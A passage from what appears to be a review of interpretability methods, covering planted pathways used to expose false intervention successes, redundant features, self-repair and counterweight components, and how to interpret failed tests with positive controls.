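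Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases where the answer is known. They planted small pathways in four language models. These pathways stay inactive on every test prompt and become active only if an intervention pushes later layers outside their normal range. After a successful intervention, they switched the pathways off. If the model's answer flipped back, the success had come from a planted pathway.

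Checking how far the altered activation was from normal ones didn't reveal these false successes. When the models chose between "he" and "she", nearest-neighbour distance separated false from genuine successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. Fitted interventions were especially likely to find the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, between 81% and 100% of its successes on this task got most of their effect from the three easier kinds of pathway.

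Liu and Chen did better by examining neurons further along the network. They limited each one to the range of values it takes on normal prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified false successes well (an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges. When only the combination of neuron values was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

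Planted pathways show only that false successes are possible. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their range. About 30% did in one Qwen2.5-7B setting, where Liu and Chen had barred DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal for subject-verb agreement. The low figures are reassuring, but the check could have missed pathways made of abnormal combinations. A fitted map can also create a false connection between two directions the model really uses, as parasite features do.

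### Redundant features and counterweights

Removing one feature at a time can also make an important feature look unimportant, because something else does the same job. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could suppress individually without ruining a recipe or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, the model wrote the outline of a recipe with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Their strict test for such codes flagged 7 of 72 answers with all three suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of similar size and none of 360 for five other sets of three features, which damaged the text in different ways.

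The study of single-token features reports redundancy on a larger scale. With the SAEs for two Llama-based models, the token's rank at most doubled after 96% to 98% of removals, compared with 62% to 71% in most of the Gemma settings. The paper attributes this to compensation by other features. But it measured the rank in the same layer as the removal, so later layers could not have affected the result. The simpler explanation is that the rest of the activation already identified the token.

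Later layers can respond as well. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer is disabled, another partly compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, which are parts of those layers, and described the repair as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation, in which the compensating parts are active all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. One or two core neurons carried just over half of each model's decision. The researchers varied the core's signal with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the decision was close to a straight line:

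$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Suppose the core adds 4 points to the margin for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 1.5 in response. Removing the core's signal removes both effects, so the margin falls by only 2.5, even though nothing has been repaired. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers chose components that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

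Setting a neuron to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input also changes it by different amounts, so two researchers could remove the same feature by standard methods and report different effects. The figure of 2.5 points correctly describes how the whole model behaves without the core, but it understates how much the core contributes directly.

### Reading a failed test

How strongly a failed test counts against a label depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of right labels that pass. Suppose half of a set of labels are right, and 2% of the wrong ones pass by chance. If 90% of the right labels pass, a label that fails has only a 9% chance of being right. If only 10% of the right labels pass, a label that fails still has a 48% chance of being right, barely below the initial 50%. Passing this weaker test would still raise the chance to 83%.

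A failed test needs a positive control whose effect is about as large as the one the label predicts. Removing a full gradient direction shows that the test can detect a large effect on a token. A researcher could also remove half, a quarter and a tenth of the direction, and record the smallest effect the test still detects. If the label predicts a smaller effect than that, the result is "not tested" rather than "not supported".
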